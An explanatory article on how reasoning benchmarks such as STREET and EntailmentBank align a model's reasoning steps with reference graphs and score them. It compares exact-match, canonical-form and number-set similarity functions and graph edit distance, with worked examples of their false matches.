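# Matching generated reasoning steps to reference reasoning graphs: similarity functions and their limits

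## Reasoning graphs and how a step match becomes a score

A language model that answers a question in arithmetic, science or logic usually writes out some intermediate steps first. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare models) can mark only the final answer or mark the steps too. Some benchmarks mark the steps by using a script to compare them with the steps of a worked solution, which annotators or a program prepared in advance. The script uses a similarity function, usually written σ(a, b), which takes the text of two steps and returns true if it counts them as the same step and false otherwise. Different similarity functions give different results for some pairs of steps, so a model's grade depends partly on which function the benchmark's designers picked.

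### Why grade the steps

A right answer is weak evidence of right reasoning if the model could have guessed it, and a random guess on a four-option science question is right a quarter of the time. Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *STREET*, criticise earlier multi-step question sets for letting models find the correct answer through accidental patterns in the data. They also found that in about 28 per cent of the wrong outputs they read on a set of maths word problems, the answer stated in the last step did not follow from that step's own equation.

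If the answer is wrong, one would look for the cause in the steps. That was a main reason Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021, *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*) built EntailmentBank, a data set of worked explanations. Checking steps by eye has become harder since then. *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning traces of tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), in which a reader can no longer see which steps depend on which.

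Comparing reasoning with a prepared solution takes a lot of work to set up but almost none afterwards, which explains much of its appeal. EntailmentBank's annotators needed about 20 minutes per question and about 600 paid hours in total. Ribeiro and colleagues report 1,467 hours for their own annotation.

### What a reasoning graph is

STREET, short for Structured Reasoning and Explanation Multi-Task, applies one format to five rather different kinds of question, all taken from existing data sets.

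| Task | Subject | Questions | Steps | Form of answer | Origin of the reference steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,840 | 5,881 | One of four options | EntailmentBank's annotators |
| SCONE | Toy worlds that change | 14,574 | 130,482 | Final state of the world | A program |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 1,030 | 4,666 | A number | Existing solutions, linked by annotators |
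| AQUA-RAT | Maths word problems | 1,152 | 7,179 | One of five options | Existing solutions, linked by annotators |
| AR-LSAT | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 500 | 2,885 | One of five options | Annotators, from scratch |

The rows add up to 19,096 questions and 151,093 steps. The paper's introduction gives 35.8 thousand questions, but only the smaller total fits the average of about 7.8 steps per question given in the same introduction. SCONE supplies 86 per cent of the steps. One of its questions might describe seven beakers of coloured chemicals and then a series of pourings and mixings. People annotated the 14,730 steps in the two mathematical tasks and the logic puzzles.

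To make a graph, a script first cuts the question, its context and any answer options into short numbered fragments, which are the premises. It cuts at punctuation marks and at the words "and" and "then", but ignores a comma or conjunction if the piece before it has fewer than five tokens. Each step of the solution becomes another numbered node, with an edge running to it from every fragment or earlier step that supports it. The graph is directed, because edges run from support to conclusion, and has no cycles, because the solution draws each conclusion only once. Ribeiro's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Reasoning and Structured Explanations in Natural Language via Analogical and Neural Learning*, which has a chapter on STREET, adds that edges carry no labels. If a step depends on an "or" or a "not", that word has to appear in a node's text.

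Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate all this with a GSM8K problem about a girl called Natalia. The script cuts the problem into three fragments: (1) she sold clips to 48 friends in April, (2) in May she sold half as many, (3) how many did she sell in the two months together? The reference graph adds three steps, which in the benchmark's written form look like this (texts shortened):

- (1) & (2) -> (4): 48/2 = 24 clips in May
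- (1) & (3) & (4) -> (5): 48 + 24 = 72 clips altogether
- (3) & (5) -> (6): the answer is 72

The first line means that fragments 1 and 2 together support step 4. The lines must be in topological order, with each step listed after everything it depends on. A language model can generate these lines as text, and a program can turn them back into a graph. A step that cites nothing has a zero in place of its premises, as in "(0) -> (12)" for the remark that an hour has 60 minutes.

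Annotators agreed fairly well on where the edges between steps go. Two annotators worked on each step, and a third broke ties. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.79 over all possible edges. In GSM8K and AQUA-RAT, the steps came ready-made from the older data sets, so kappa doesn't measure whether two annotators would have divided a solution into the same steps.

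### Which node to compare with which

Comparing a model's graph with the reference graph requires deciding which generated node to compare with which reference node (the alignment), and then whether their texts match. EntailmentBank and STREET align steps by the premises that support them. Pairing steps by position, third with third, would be simplest, but one extra step near the beginning would misalign every pair after it. Pairing each step with the reference step whose text is most similar would avoid that, but then both the alignment and the match would depend on wording.

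EntailmentBank contains 1,840 explanations of answers to ARC science questions, with 5,881 steps in total. Each explanation is a tree. Its leaves are simple facts such as "a mirror is a kind of reflective object", its intermediate nodes are conclusions the annotators wrote, and its root, called the hypothesis, restates the question and its answer as one sentence. The average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps. A model receives the hypothesis and has to build the tree. In the easiest version, it also gets exactly the right leaves. In a harder one, it gets 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences as well, and in the hardest, it has to search a whole corpus for the leaves. To make automatic grading possible, Dalvi and colleagues treat only the reference tree and reorderings of it as valid.

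Their alignment, a variant of one that Inoue and colleagues published in 2020, works as follows:

1. For every intermediate conclusion in either tree, collect the leaf sentences on which it ultimately rests.
2. For each generated conclusion, compare its set of leaves with that of every reference conclusion, using the Jaccard overlap: the number of sentences the two sets share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them.
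3. Pair the generated conclusion with the reference conclusion that has the highest overlap, taking the first one if there is a tie.
4. If every overlap is zero, pair the generated conclusion with a dummy node whose text is blank.

Suppose the reference derives g1 from sentences 1 and 2, derives g2 from sentences 3 and 4, and joins g1 and g2 to reach the root. The model derives m1 from sentences 1 and 3, derives m2 from m1 and sentence 2, and then adds sentence 4 to reach the root. The leaves of m1 are {1, 3}, which overlap one third with each of g1 and g2, so m1 is matched to g1 because g1 comes first. The leaves of m2 are {1, 2, 3}, which overlap two thirds with g1 and only one quarter with g2. So m2 is also matched to g1, which the published procedure doesn't prevent, and g2 is left unmatched.

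The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two groups one to one with the best total score, would prevent this. *FOLBench* (2026), an evaluation suite that turns sentences into graphs of logical formulas, uses the algorithm to match the nodes of a candidate graph to those of a reference graph. In the example above, maximising total Jaccard overlap would pair m2 with g1 and m1 with g2.

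The dummy node is meant for steps unrelated to the reference, but it also penalizes some sensible ones. Suppose a reference combines sentences 1 and 2 into g1, then combines g1 with sentences 3 and 4 to reach the root. A model might sensibly combine 3 and 4 first. That step shares no leaves with g1, so the script pairs it with a blank text, and any useful similarity function will reject a match between a real sentence and a blank.

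After pairing the steps, Dalvi and colleagues compute separate scores for the leaves, the steps and the intermediate conclusions. A step counts as correct if it cites exactly the same inputs as its partner, whatever it concludes, and a conclusion counts as correct if its text passes the similarity function. Each score is an F1, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of generated items that match something in the reference and recall (R) is the share of reference items matched by something generated. A tree counts as correct overall only if everything in it is correct. These scores can differ widely, as they did for the authors' own model, built on the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. In the easiest version of the task, it scored 99.0 on leaves, as expected given that it received only correct ones, 71.2 on conclusions and 51.5 on steps, and 35.3 per cent of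 its trees were entirely correct.

STREET's alignment is harder to determine. Ribeiro and colleagues write that they use the premises as anchors and match steps "according to their ancestors in a topological ordering". They refer the reader to an appendix for details, but it lists the similarity functions and has no matching algorithm. In his thesis, Ribeiro repeats that premises anchor the alignment and again refers to an appendix that covers only the similarity functions. The README in Amazon Science's *STREET* repository describes the annotations and a script that generates the data, but doesn't mention scoring code.

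One can reconstruct the general idea. Both graphs start from the same numbered fragments, so the script can match the premises without reading their text. It can then go through the generated steps in order and look for the reference step with corresponding ancestors. This may well be EntailmentBank's method with modifications. Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues restated that method in two short steps in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (2022), a year before STREET, which has the same lead author.

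Some modification must have been necessary, though, because EntailmentBank's rule would fail on arithmetic. In another GSM8K problem in STREET, two brothers are aged 8 and 12, and the task is to find in how many years their combined age will be 44. Step (5) adds the two ages to get 20. Step (6) cites only step (5) and states that the sum grows by 2 each year. Both steps therefore rest on the same two fragments. A rule that compares only leaf sets and breaks ties by taking the first candidate would match a perfect copy of step (6) to step (5) and mark it wrong. Going through the graph in topological order and comparing immediate premises would distinguish the two steps. It is unclear whether STREET's script does exactly this or how it handles ties. Comparing premises would not work for steps that have none, and STREET excludes those steps from the comparison.

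### From matched nodes to a score

STREET reports three numbers. One is answer accuracy, the share of questions with the right final answer. The other two cannot exceed it, because a graph with a wrong answer counts as wrong regardless of its steps.

Ribeiro defines graph accuracy as 1 if the two nodes in every aligned pair match in text, according to σ, and cite the same set of nodes. Otherwise it is 0.

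Graph similarity is meant to be gentler. It uses the graph edit distance δ, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other, where a change can insert, delete or substitute a node or an edge, and each change costs 1. The idea comes from spelling: "cat" is one insertion away from "cart". With N for the number of nodes, E for the number of edges, and the subscripts p and g for the predicted and the reference ("gold") graph, the formula is

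sim = 1 − δ / max(N_p + E_p, N_g + E_g)

so the script divides the number of edits by the size of the larger graph. If the answer is wrong, the similarity is 0 by decree.

Finding the smallest number of edits is NP-hard, and no known method does it quickly for all graphs, so Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation from NetworkX, a Python library. According to the library's documentation, its *graph_edit_distance* function accepts a function called node_match, which takes two nodes and returns true if they count as equal. This is where σ enters the calculation. If the user supplies neither this function nor substitution costs, NetworkX ignores the contents of the nodes, and two graphs of the same shape are at distance zero even if one contains gibberish. The user can also set a time limit, after which the function returns the best distance it has found so far. Stopping early can only make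 the distance too large and the similarity too low, and I expect this to affect large graphs most.

The edit-distance search also chooses its own pairing of nodes, the one that gives the smallest distance. Graph accuracy uses the alignment by ancestors, so the two measures can in principle compare the same step with different partners. In the edit distance, σ also has some influence on the pairing, because a matching pair adds less to the distance than a non-matching one.

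### The Natalia graph, worked through

The reference graph for Natalia's clips has six nodes, if premises count as nodes, and seven edges: two into step (4), three into step (5) and two into the answer. Its size is therefore 13.

Suppose a model reproduces the graph exactly, except that its step (4) reads "she sold 24 clips in May". For GSM8K, the similarity function compares the numbers in the two steps. The reference step contains 48, 2 and 24, but the model's step contains only 24, so the match fails. Graph accuracy drops from 1 to 0. The edit distance is a single substitution, so graph similarity drops only to 12/13, about 0.92.

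Now suppose the model does both calculations in one go. It cites fragments (1), (2) and (3) for a step that reads "48 + 48/2 = 72 clips altogether", and then gives the answer. Its graph has five nodes and five edges. If every premise stays paired with itself, the cheapest way to turn this graph into the reference treats the merged step as a version of step (5), and then needs these edits:

- insert the missing step (4)
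- substitute the text of the merged step, since its numbers are 48, 2 and 72 where step (5) has 48, 24 and 72
- insert the edges from (1) to (4), from (2) to (4) and from (4) to (5)
- delete the edge from (2) to the merged step, because the reference has no edge from (2) to (5)

The total is six, which gives a similarity of 7/13, or about 0.54, even though the model made no mistakes. Treating the merged step as a version of step (4) would raise the total to eight.

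A search that can pair any node with any other needs only five edits. It rewrites fragment (2) as step (4), rewrites the merged step as step (5), and then inserts a new fragment (2) and the edges from (1) and (2) to (4). The similarity would be 8/13, about 0.62. Ribeiro and colleagues don't mention whether their script rules out such pairings. The counts in the following table are based on pairing every premise with itself.

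| What the model writes | Edits | Graph accuracy | Graph similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference graph | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same graph, but one step fails to match | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Merged step that happens to contain 48, 24 and 72 | 5 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Merged step with other numbers | 6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| The same, without citing the question (3) for that step | 7 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Correct steps, wrong final answer | any | 0 | 0 |

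The text of a step has very little effect on the score. A failed match lowers it by one thirteenth, while dividing the same work into different steps lowers it by five or six times as much, because a change in steps also changes the edges. Omitting a reference to the question lowers the score exactly as much as an error in an intermediate calculation, provided the final answer is still correct. The three premise nodes reduce the penalty in every row because the model doesn't have to produce them and they still count in the denominator.

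The number of edits also depends on how moved edges are counted. NetworkX matches edges according to how their two nodes are matched, so a moved edge counts as a deletion and an insertion. Ribeiro's thesis includes an example, also with six nodes and seven edges, in which four edits give a score of 0.69, but in the caption Ribeiro counts a moved edge as one substitution. Counted that way, the merged Natalia graph would need five edits and score 0.62.

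Zhang and colleagues still measured edit similarity to reference graphs in 2026, but papers normalise edit distance differently and so can report different similarities for the same pair of graphs. *FOLBench* counts only changes to nodes and divides by the number of nodes in the larger graph. *GRAPHEVAL* (2026), which compares several graphs from one model with each other to estimate the model's uncertainty, divides by the average number of nodes. If that average is 5.5, six edits give a distance of 1.09, and subtracting it from 1 would give a negative similarity. *GRAPHEVAL* instead converts the normalised distance into a similarity using an exponential curve that falls towards zero.

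### STREET's results and why the columns don't compare

Ribeiro and colleagues tested two models that are now outdated. They trained T5-large (770 million parameters) separately on each task, and prompted GPT-3 (text-davinci-002, 175 billion parameters) with at most five worked examples. All results are percentages.

| Measure | Model | SCONE | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | ARC | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
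| Answer accuracy | Guessing | – | – | 20.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| | T5 | 69.6 | 10.4 | 28.7 | 93.5 | 28.0 |
| | GPT-3 | 2.3 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 72.9 | 19.0 |
| Graph accuracy | T5 | 60.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| | GPT-3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Graph similarity | T5 | 67.0 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| | GPT-3 | 1.9 | 16.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 | 1.1 |

Within a column, both models are scored with the same similarity function. But the similarity rows don't measure reasoning alone, because every wrong answer counts as zero in the average. On GSM8K, GPT-3's similarity score is about three times T5's (16.0 against 5.4), but GPT-3 also answered more than three times as many questions correctly. Dividing similarity by answer accuracy gives the average similarity among correctly answered questions, which is slightly higher for T5 (0.52) than for GPT-3 (0.46). Ribeiro does the same division for T5 on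 other tasks and gets about 96 per cent on SCONE and about 3 per cent on AQUA-RAT.

T5 had another advantage that has little to do with reasoning. Training on a task's reference graphs teaches a model how those graphs divide up a problem and phrase a step, and GPT-3 had at most five examples to learn this from.

Graph accuracy is close to zero outside ARC and SCONE. *Eliciting Better Multilingual Structured Reasoning from LLMs through Code* (Li, Alkhouli and colleagues, 2024), which translates STREET into five more languages, counts 270 GSM8K questions in the test set. By that count, the 0.7 per cent that each model scored on GSM8K amounts to two graphs. Li and colleagues kept the reference graphs and translated the text in them, but reported only answer accuracy. One reason was that models of about 7 billion parameters had scored close to zero on graph similarity even in STREET's own written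 format, which is too low to rank models by.

Graph accuracy can't be compared fairly across the table's columns, because σ changes from column to column. On SCONE, two steps match only if their texts are identical. On GSM8K and AQUA-RAT, they match if they contain the same set of numbers. On ARC and AR-LSAT, they match if a trained metric called BLEURT gives the pair a score above 0.25. T5's 60.0 on SCONE and 17.1 on ARC were therefore scored under different matching rules. Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless compare tasks when they suggest that the higher the answer accuracy on a task, the likelier the model is to produce a correct graph for it. The T5 rows fit this suggestion badly, since answer accuracy is much higher on ARC than on SCONE while graph accuracy is much lower.

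The tasks also differ in other ways that affect the scores. SCONE's reference steps come from a program and follow a fixed pattern, and there are thousands of them to learn from, so a model can realistically be expected to match them word for word. There are 500 logic puzzles, and people wrote their reference steps freely. Some references are also odd. The AQUA-RAT sample in the paper's appendix converts 540 miles per hour into miles per minute by multiplying by 60, and gets 32,400. The right figure is 9, which isn't among the options. In the AR-LSAT sample, four steps work out who may share a locker but don't connect to the answer, which follows from a separate line that cites no premises. A model that connected its reasoning to its answer would lose marks for it. Two samples can't show how common such references are, but they come from the two tasks with the lowest graph scores, and readers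 can't tell from the table whether a low score reflects a failure of the model, the reference or σ.

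## Requiring identical text

The strictest similarity function accepts two steps only if their texts are identical, character for character. Ribeiro and colleagues use it for SCONE.

Requiring identical text takes almost no computation, needs no model, and gives every laboratory the same result. It has no cut-off that researchers could adjust to favor their own system. Its main advantage is that it rejects any step that makes a different claim, however similar the step sounds. The one exception is a sentence that means different things at different points in the reasoning. In STREET's sample question about geometric figures, "position 1 has figure B" appears twice in the reference, once after the first swap and again after a later swap is undone. Only the premises distinguish the two steps, so the rule still depends on a good alignment.

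### A SCONE proof

SCONE's worlds are small enough to describe with a fixed set of sentences. *Situated Mapping of Sequential Instructions to Actions with Single-step Reward Observation* (2018) describes three of them. Alchemy has seven beakers, each holding up to four chemicals. Scene has ten positions in a row, each with at most one person, who wears a coloured shirt and sometimes a coloured hat. Tangrams has a list of at most five different figures, so 30 sentences are enough to describe every possible state of a single position. The reference steps all use one sentence pattern, so two steps that describe the same state of a position always have identical text.

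STREET's sample from Scene starts with a man in a red shirt and yellow hat at position 5 and nobody anywhere else. Fragments 1 to 10 describe the positions, and fragments 11 to 15 are the instructions, paraphrased here:

| Instruction | Premises cited | Reference step |
|---|---|---|
| (11) A man in yellow appears to the right of the man with the hat | 6, 11 | (16) position 6 has person in yellow shirt and no hat |
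| (12) Another man in yellow appears at the left end | 1, 12 | (17) position 1 has person in yellow shirt and no hat |
| (13) He leaves | 13, 17 | (18) position 1 has no person |
| (14) The man with the hat moves one place left | 4, 5, 14 | (19) position 4 has person in red shirt and yellow hat |
| (14), continued | 5, 14 | (20) position 5 has no person |
| (15) A man in red appears to his right | 15, 20 | (21) position 5 has person in red shirt and no hat |

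At the end, positions 4, 5 and 6 are occupied. SCONE's graphs have no separate answer node, so the script extracts the final state from the steps, presumably by taking the last step about each position.

Suppose a model wrongly identifies the man who leaves in instruction 13 as the one at position 6. It generates "position 6 has no person", which differs from the reference by one character. The model has removed the wrong man, and its final state is wrong. Exact matching catches this mistake, but most sentence similarity measures would give the pair a very high score.

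The premises cited in this proof are less reliable than its text. Step (16) places the first man in yellow at position 6 without citing fragment 5, which is needed because it gives the position of the man with the hat. Step (21) likewise omits step (19), which gives his new position. A model that cited these missing premises would produce a more complete proof but still fail on graph accuracy, even if every sentence were identical to the reference.

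### The cost in false non-matches

If a model writes "position 1 is empty" for step (18), the rule produces a false non-match, which means it rejects a correct step as different from the reference. Ordinary English phrasing can also cause false non-matches. The pattern has no article before "person", so "position 6 has a person in yellow shirt and no hat" fails, as does a version that doesn't mention a hat because the person isn't wearing one.

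As with Natalia's clips, one such step reduces graph accuracy to zero but barely lowers graph similarity. The Scene graph has 21 nodes and 13 edges, so one substitution leaves a similarity of 33/34, or 0.97. A model that reworded all six steps would still score 28/34, or 0.82, if the script could read the final state from its sentences. If it couldn't, the answer would count as wrong, lowering SCONE's answer accuracy, and both graph scores would be zero.

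So the rule tests whether the model has learned the format as well as whether it has kept track of the world. But T5's training on the format can't explain most of the gap between its graph accuracy and GPT-3's (60.0 against 1.2 per cent). GPT-3 answered only 2.3 per cent of the questions correctly, so even a σ that accepted every step could have raised its graph accuracy by only about one point.

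GPT-3 may still have lost answers because the script couldn't read them. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a sample of wrong outputs by hand and found that in about 83 per cent of GPT-3's, the conclusion of the first step was incorrect. If they judged those conclusions by meaning, wording can explain at most the other 17 per cent of its wrong outputs. Counting all of those as correct would raise GPT-3's answer accuracy to about 19 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent for T5. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 did poorly because too few examples fitted into the prompt, or because the task was unlike anything in its training data.

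A later model is a better comparison because it could do the task. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, gave GPT-4 three worked examples and tested it on 50 SCONE questions. It answered 66 per cent correctly, almost as many as T5, but only 32 per cent of its graphs matched the reference. So 17 of its 33 right answers came with a graph that counted as wrong, compared with about one in seven for T5. Fifty questions is a small sample, but allowing for sampling error alone, GPT-4's graph accuracy would be between about 21 and 46 per cent, still well below T5's 60.

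Chen and colleagues blame GPT-4's low graph scores across STREET on hallucination (invented content), but they don't break the failures down. On SCONE, I find it at least as plausible that GPT-4 hadn't learned the reference graphs' conventions. Training teaches a model which sentence to write and which premises the program happens to cite, including the omissions in steps (16) and (21). GPT-4 had to guess both from three examples. The scores can't show how many of the 17 graphs failed on wording, on premises or on actual mistakes.

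Format matters much less when a model has hardly seen any other format. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained a model of 107 million parameters from scratch on 3.14 billion tokens of generated stories, some of which concern who owns or holds an object and whether it is intact. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning. A wrong answer earned nothing, a right answer without a full match earned 0.2, and a right answer whose parsed reasoning fully matched the reference earned 1. Because four fifths of the reward depended on the match, a lenient σ would have risked reinforcing any wrong steps it accepted. The strict σ did little harm because the model had learned to write from the same generator that produced the references.

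### Converting to a canonical form first

Few subjects are as regular as SCONE. Li and colleagues even left it out when they translated STREET, calling it "quite abstract". The usual way to keep exact comparison for more varied text is to convert each step to a canonical form, a notation in which each claim has exactly one spelling. If c is the conversion, the rule becomes:

σ(a, b) is true if and only if c(a) = c(b)

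The comparison is as strict as before, but c can fail in three ways. It can produce different text for two versions of the same claim, which causes a false non-match. It can produce the same text for two different claims, which causes a false match, where a wrong step is accepted as equal to the reference. It can also fail to parse the step.

The easiest conversion uses sentence identifiers instead of text. *PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) works with puzzles that list numbered facts and rules in English. Its model predicts which facts and rules belong in the proof, and then which of them to connect. The nodes are therefore identifiers, and comparing two proofs means comparing their sets of nodes and edges. A proof counts as correct only if it exactly matches at least one reference proof.

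*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) used the same kind of puzzle and the same strict score. On questions that needed five steps of reasoning, the ProofWriter model and PRover both answered 99.3 per cent correctly, but 86.4 per cent of ProofWriter's proofs matched a reference, compared with 65.1 per cent of PRover's. Exact comparison thus showed a large difference between two systems that answered equally well, without anyone having to judge individual sentences.

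Identifiers work for sentences given in the question, but intermediate conclusions have no identifiers there. ProofWriter writes these conclusions as text. In one example, it reasons that Charlie is blue, so he is kind, so he is young, and since he is also big, he is quiet. Tafjord and colleagues ignored the intermediate conclusions when comparing ProofWriter with PRover, which doesn't produce them. In that comparison, ProofWriter could therefore have written "Charlie is cold" instead of "Charlie is kind" and received the same score, as long as it cited the right facts and rules.

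PRover's treatment of negation can also produce false matches. In these puzzles, anything the rules can't prove counts as false, so a proof may rest on "the bald eagle is not kind" because nothing shows that it is kind. The data label every such statement NAF, for "negation as failure", and Saha and colleagues merge them all into a single node. If one proof needs the eagle not to be kind and another needs it not to be young, both contain the same NAF node, so σ matches the two premises even though they differ.

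**Parsing with a grammar.** In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) converted the conclusions too. Their data set, PrOntoQA, starts from logical formulas and turns them into simple English with a small grammar. Running the grammar in reverse turns a model's sentences back into formulas. "Every cat is a carnivore" and "Cats are carnivores" both become ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)), meaning that for every x, if x is a cat then x is a carnivore. String comparison would have rejected a step in one of their examples, which uses made-up animals: the reference has "Every zumpus is a numpus" and the model wrote "Zumpuses are numpuses".

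A sentence that the grammar can't parse counts as incorrect, so some sensitivity to format remains, though it may be slight when the sentences are this simple. In the hardest setting with made-up animals, with only eight examples in the prompt, 93.2 per cent of the model's steps were parseable, valid and the same size as those in the reference proofs. The model was text-davinci-002, the same version of GPT-3 that did badly on SCONE, which is one more reason to doubt that wording was its main problem there.

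Parsing can't fix differences in how a proof is divided into steps. A model may go from "Fae is a cat" straight to "Fae is a carnivore" without stating the rule in between. Saparov and He call this a non-atomic step, and their strictest measure rejects any proof that depends on one. Across 48 experiments, that measure agreed poorly with answer accuracy, while measures that allowed such steps agreed better. They conclude that strict scoring may underestimate reasoning ability. Their argument is slightly circular, since they use answer accuracy to validate a measure meant to check whether answers are good evidence of reasoning.

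**Writing formulas from the start.** A benchmark can also require steps in logical notation, so no conversion is needed. *FOL-Traces* (2025) gives a model a chain of equivalent formulas and asks it to fill in the last one or two. In a schematic example, the reference is P ⇔ ¬P ⇔ False and the prediction is P ⇔ Q ⇔ False. The final step matches, but the chain as a whole doesn't. The match must be exact because all formulas in a valid chain are equivalent. If σ accepted any logically equivalent formula, a model could fill every blank by repeating the first formula in the chain.

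Formal steps also let a program check the references themselves. *JustLogic* (2025) tested all 7,000 of its proofs with truth tables, which try every combination of true and false. The premises entailed the stated conclusion in every proof, but 28 of the answer labels disagreed with the checker. The free-text solutions in AQUA-RAT would have to be formalised before a program could check them this way.

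Formalising ordinary English is harder, partly because someone has to name the predicates. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) includes an example in which "Brecken has experienced heartbreak" becomes has_experienced_heartbreak(Brecken), with the predicate name copied from the sentence. If a model wrote that someone had broken Brecken's heart, a converter that named predicates this way would produce a different formula, and the two formulas would fail to match just as the sentences did.

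*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles differences in wording by giving a language model a fixed list of entities and predicates for each puzzle, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" are parsed into the same form. Ordinary code then compares each step with earlier points in the same reasoning to find repetitions and unsupported deductions. The same conversion could be used to compare steps with a reference graph. The parser's accuracy was 0.89 or above on each of three tasks, but a strict score needs every step to be right. At 0.89 per step, and if errors are independent, a graph of eight steps would be parsed without error only 39 per cent of the time.

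Hand-written rules are more predictable but miss some claims. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) first uses rules to extract claims from puzzle solutions, then has a language model add the claims that the rules missed. It uses a further prompt to have a model delete any claim that no sentence in the solution contains. The prompts also specify how the solution numbers its coordinates, because the output always counts from 0. An error in converting the coordinates would shift every claim by one place, so none of the claims in a perfect solution would match the reference.

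Unlike a grammar, a language model may also misread a wrong step as the correct one the writer meant, and so remove the mistake before the comparison can detect it.

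## Comparing the numbers or formulas in a step

The worked solutions in GSM8K and AQUA-RAT are ordinary prose with calculations in it. No small grammar could parse them, and a model would hardly ever reproduce one word for word. For these two tasks, Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ignore the prose and compare only the numbers. A script extracts every mathematical value from each step and declares a match if both steps contain the same set of values. With v(a) for the set of values in step a, the rule is:

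σ(a, b) is true if and only if v(a) = v(b)

"Natalia sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May" becomes the set {48, 2, 24}. "Her May sales came to 48 / 2 = 24" gives the same set, so the two steps match although they share few words. "48 / 2 = 26" gives {48, 2, 26}, which does not match. The rule ignores wording but still checks the calculation, and it needs no trained model or cut-off. It should also work fairly well on translated steps, since many languages write numbers with the same digits.

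A step can also be wrong for reasons other than miscalculation. In a sample of GSM8K outputs with wrong answers, Ribeiro and colleagues attributed about 12 per cent of GPT-3's incorrect steps and 30 per cent of T5's to calculation errors. In about 37 per cent of the outputs, the model seemed to have misunderstood the question or used the wrong formula in one of the steps. Such a mistake often changes the numbers, but not always.

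### Testing the rule on cases

The table below compares hypothetical model steps with reference steps. Nearly all the reference steps come from examples published by Ribeiro and colleagues. Several concern Oliver, who trains for 4 hours on Monday, 2 hours less on Tuesday, twice Monday's time on Wednesday and twice Tuesday's time on Thursday.

| Model's step | Reference step | Values (model; reference) | Result |
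|---|---|---|---|
| Her May sales came to 48 / 2 = 24 | Natalia sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May | {48, 2, 24}; the same | Correct match |
| She sold 24 * 2 = 48 clips in May | As above | {24, 2, 48}; the same | False match |
| Her friend sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips in April | As above | {48, 2, 24}; the same | False match |
| On Thursday he trained two hours more than on Tuesday, 2 + 2 = 4 | On Thursday he trained twice as much as on Tuesday, 2 * 2 = 4 | {2, 4}; the same | False match |
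| In total, 4 + 2 + 8 = 18 hours | In total, 4 + 2 + 8 + 4 = 18 hours | {4, 2, 8, 18}; the same | False match |
| 1/13 = k/7 | 1/13 = 7/k | {1, 13, 7}; the same | False match |
| 1 km = 0.6 miles | 0.6 kilometers = 1 mile | {1, 0.6}; the same | Match between contradictory claims |
| Now multiply by sixty | Correct answer - A | { }; the same | False match |
| Half of 48 is 24 | Natalia sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May | {48, 24}; {48, 2, 24} | False non-match |
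| 48 * 0.5 = 24 | As above | {48, 0.5, 24}; {48, 2, 24} | False non-match |
| It will take 24 / 2 = 12 years | Both brothers will be 44 years old together after 24 / 2 = 12 years | {24, 2, 12}; {44, 24, 2, 12} | False non-match |
| 60% of 30 is 18 | He needs 18 cards because 30 * 0.6 = 18 | {60, 30, 18}; {18, 30, 0.6} | Probably a false non-match |

The false matches occur because the set omits operation signs, names, units, unknowns and the order of the numbers. The mistake about Thursday is particularly hard to catch because "two hours more" and "twice as much" both give 4 hours here, so Oliver's total is still correct.

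A set also holds each value only once, which is why the sum that omits Thursday's 4 hours passes. Counting repeats would catch this error but would also reject some correct steps. In the problem about two brothers, the reference explains that 1 year adds 1 * 2 = 2 years to their combined age. A model could correctly write 1 + 1 = 2 instead. Both steps give the set {1, 2}, but the reference contains 2 twice and the model's step contains it once. Counting repeats also wouldn't distinguish 2 + 2 = 4 from 2 * 2 = 4.

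In the kilometre example, the model's step is correct. The question gives the conversion "1km = 0.6 miles", and the reference step reverses it. The rule treats the two steps as matching, so it accepts the model's step, which a stricter comparison would have marked wrong.

Differences in wording can still cause false non-matches. Writing "half" instead of "divided by 2" removes a number from the set. Mentioning the target age of 44 again adds one, even though the division doesn't use it.

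Whether two steps match sometimes depends on details that the published description leaves out. In the only example, the script reads "48 / 2" as two numbers, so it presumably reads the fraction 1/2 as {1, 2} rather than 0.5. It is unclear whether the script converts 60% to 0.6, reads the word "two" as a number, or treats 32,400 as one value. If it splits numbers at commas, a generated step with "32,400" won't match a reference step with "32400". The repository README from Ribeiro and colleagues doesn't specify these details either.

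The description also makes no exception for steps without numbers. Two empty sets are equal, so any two such steps match if the script follows the description literally. One such reference step in AQUA-RAT is "Correct answer - A". It cites premises, so the rule that excludes steps without premises doesn't remove it.

### How alignment limits false matches

STREET's script applies σ only to pairs of steps that it has already aligned by their ancestors, which prevents some false matches between steps that contain the same numbers. Oliver's reference solution has two steps with the same set of numbers: 4 - 2 = 2 for Tuesday and 2 * 2 = 4 for Thursday. The Tuesday step uses Monday's hours and the remark about 2 hours less, while the Thursday step uses the Tuesday result and a different part of the question. Because the two steps have different ancestors, a model can't earn credit for the Thursday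 step by writing the Tuesday calculation twice with the same premises.

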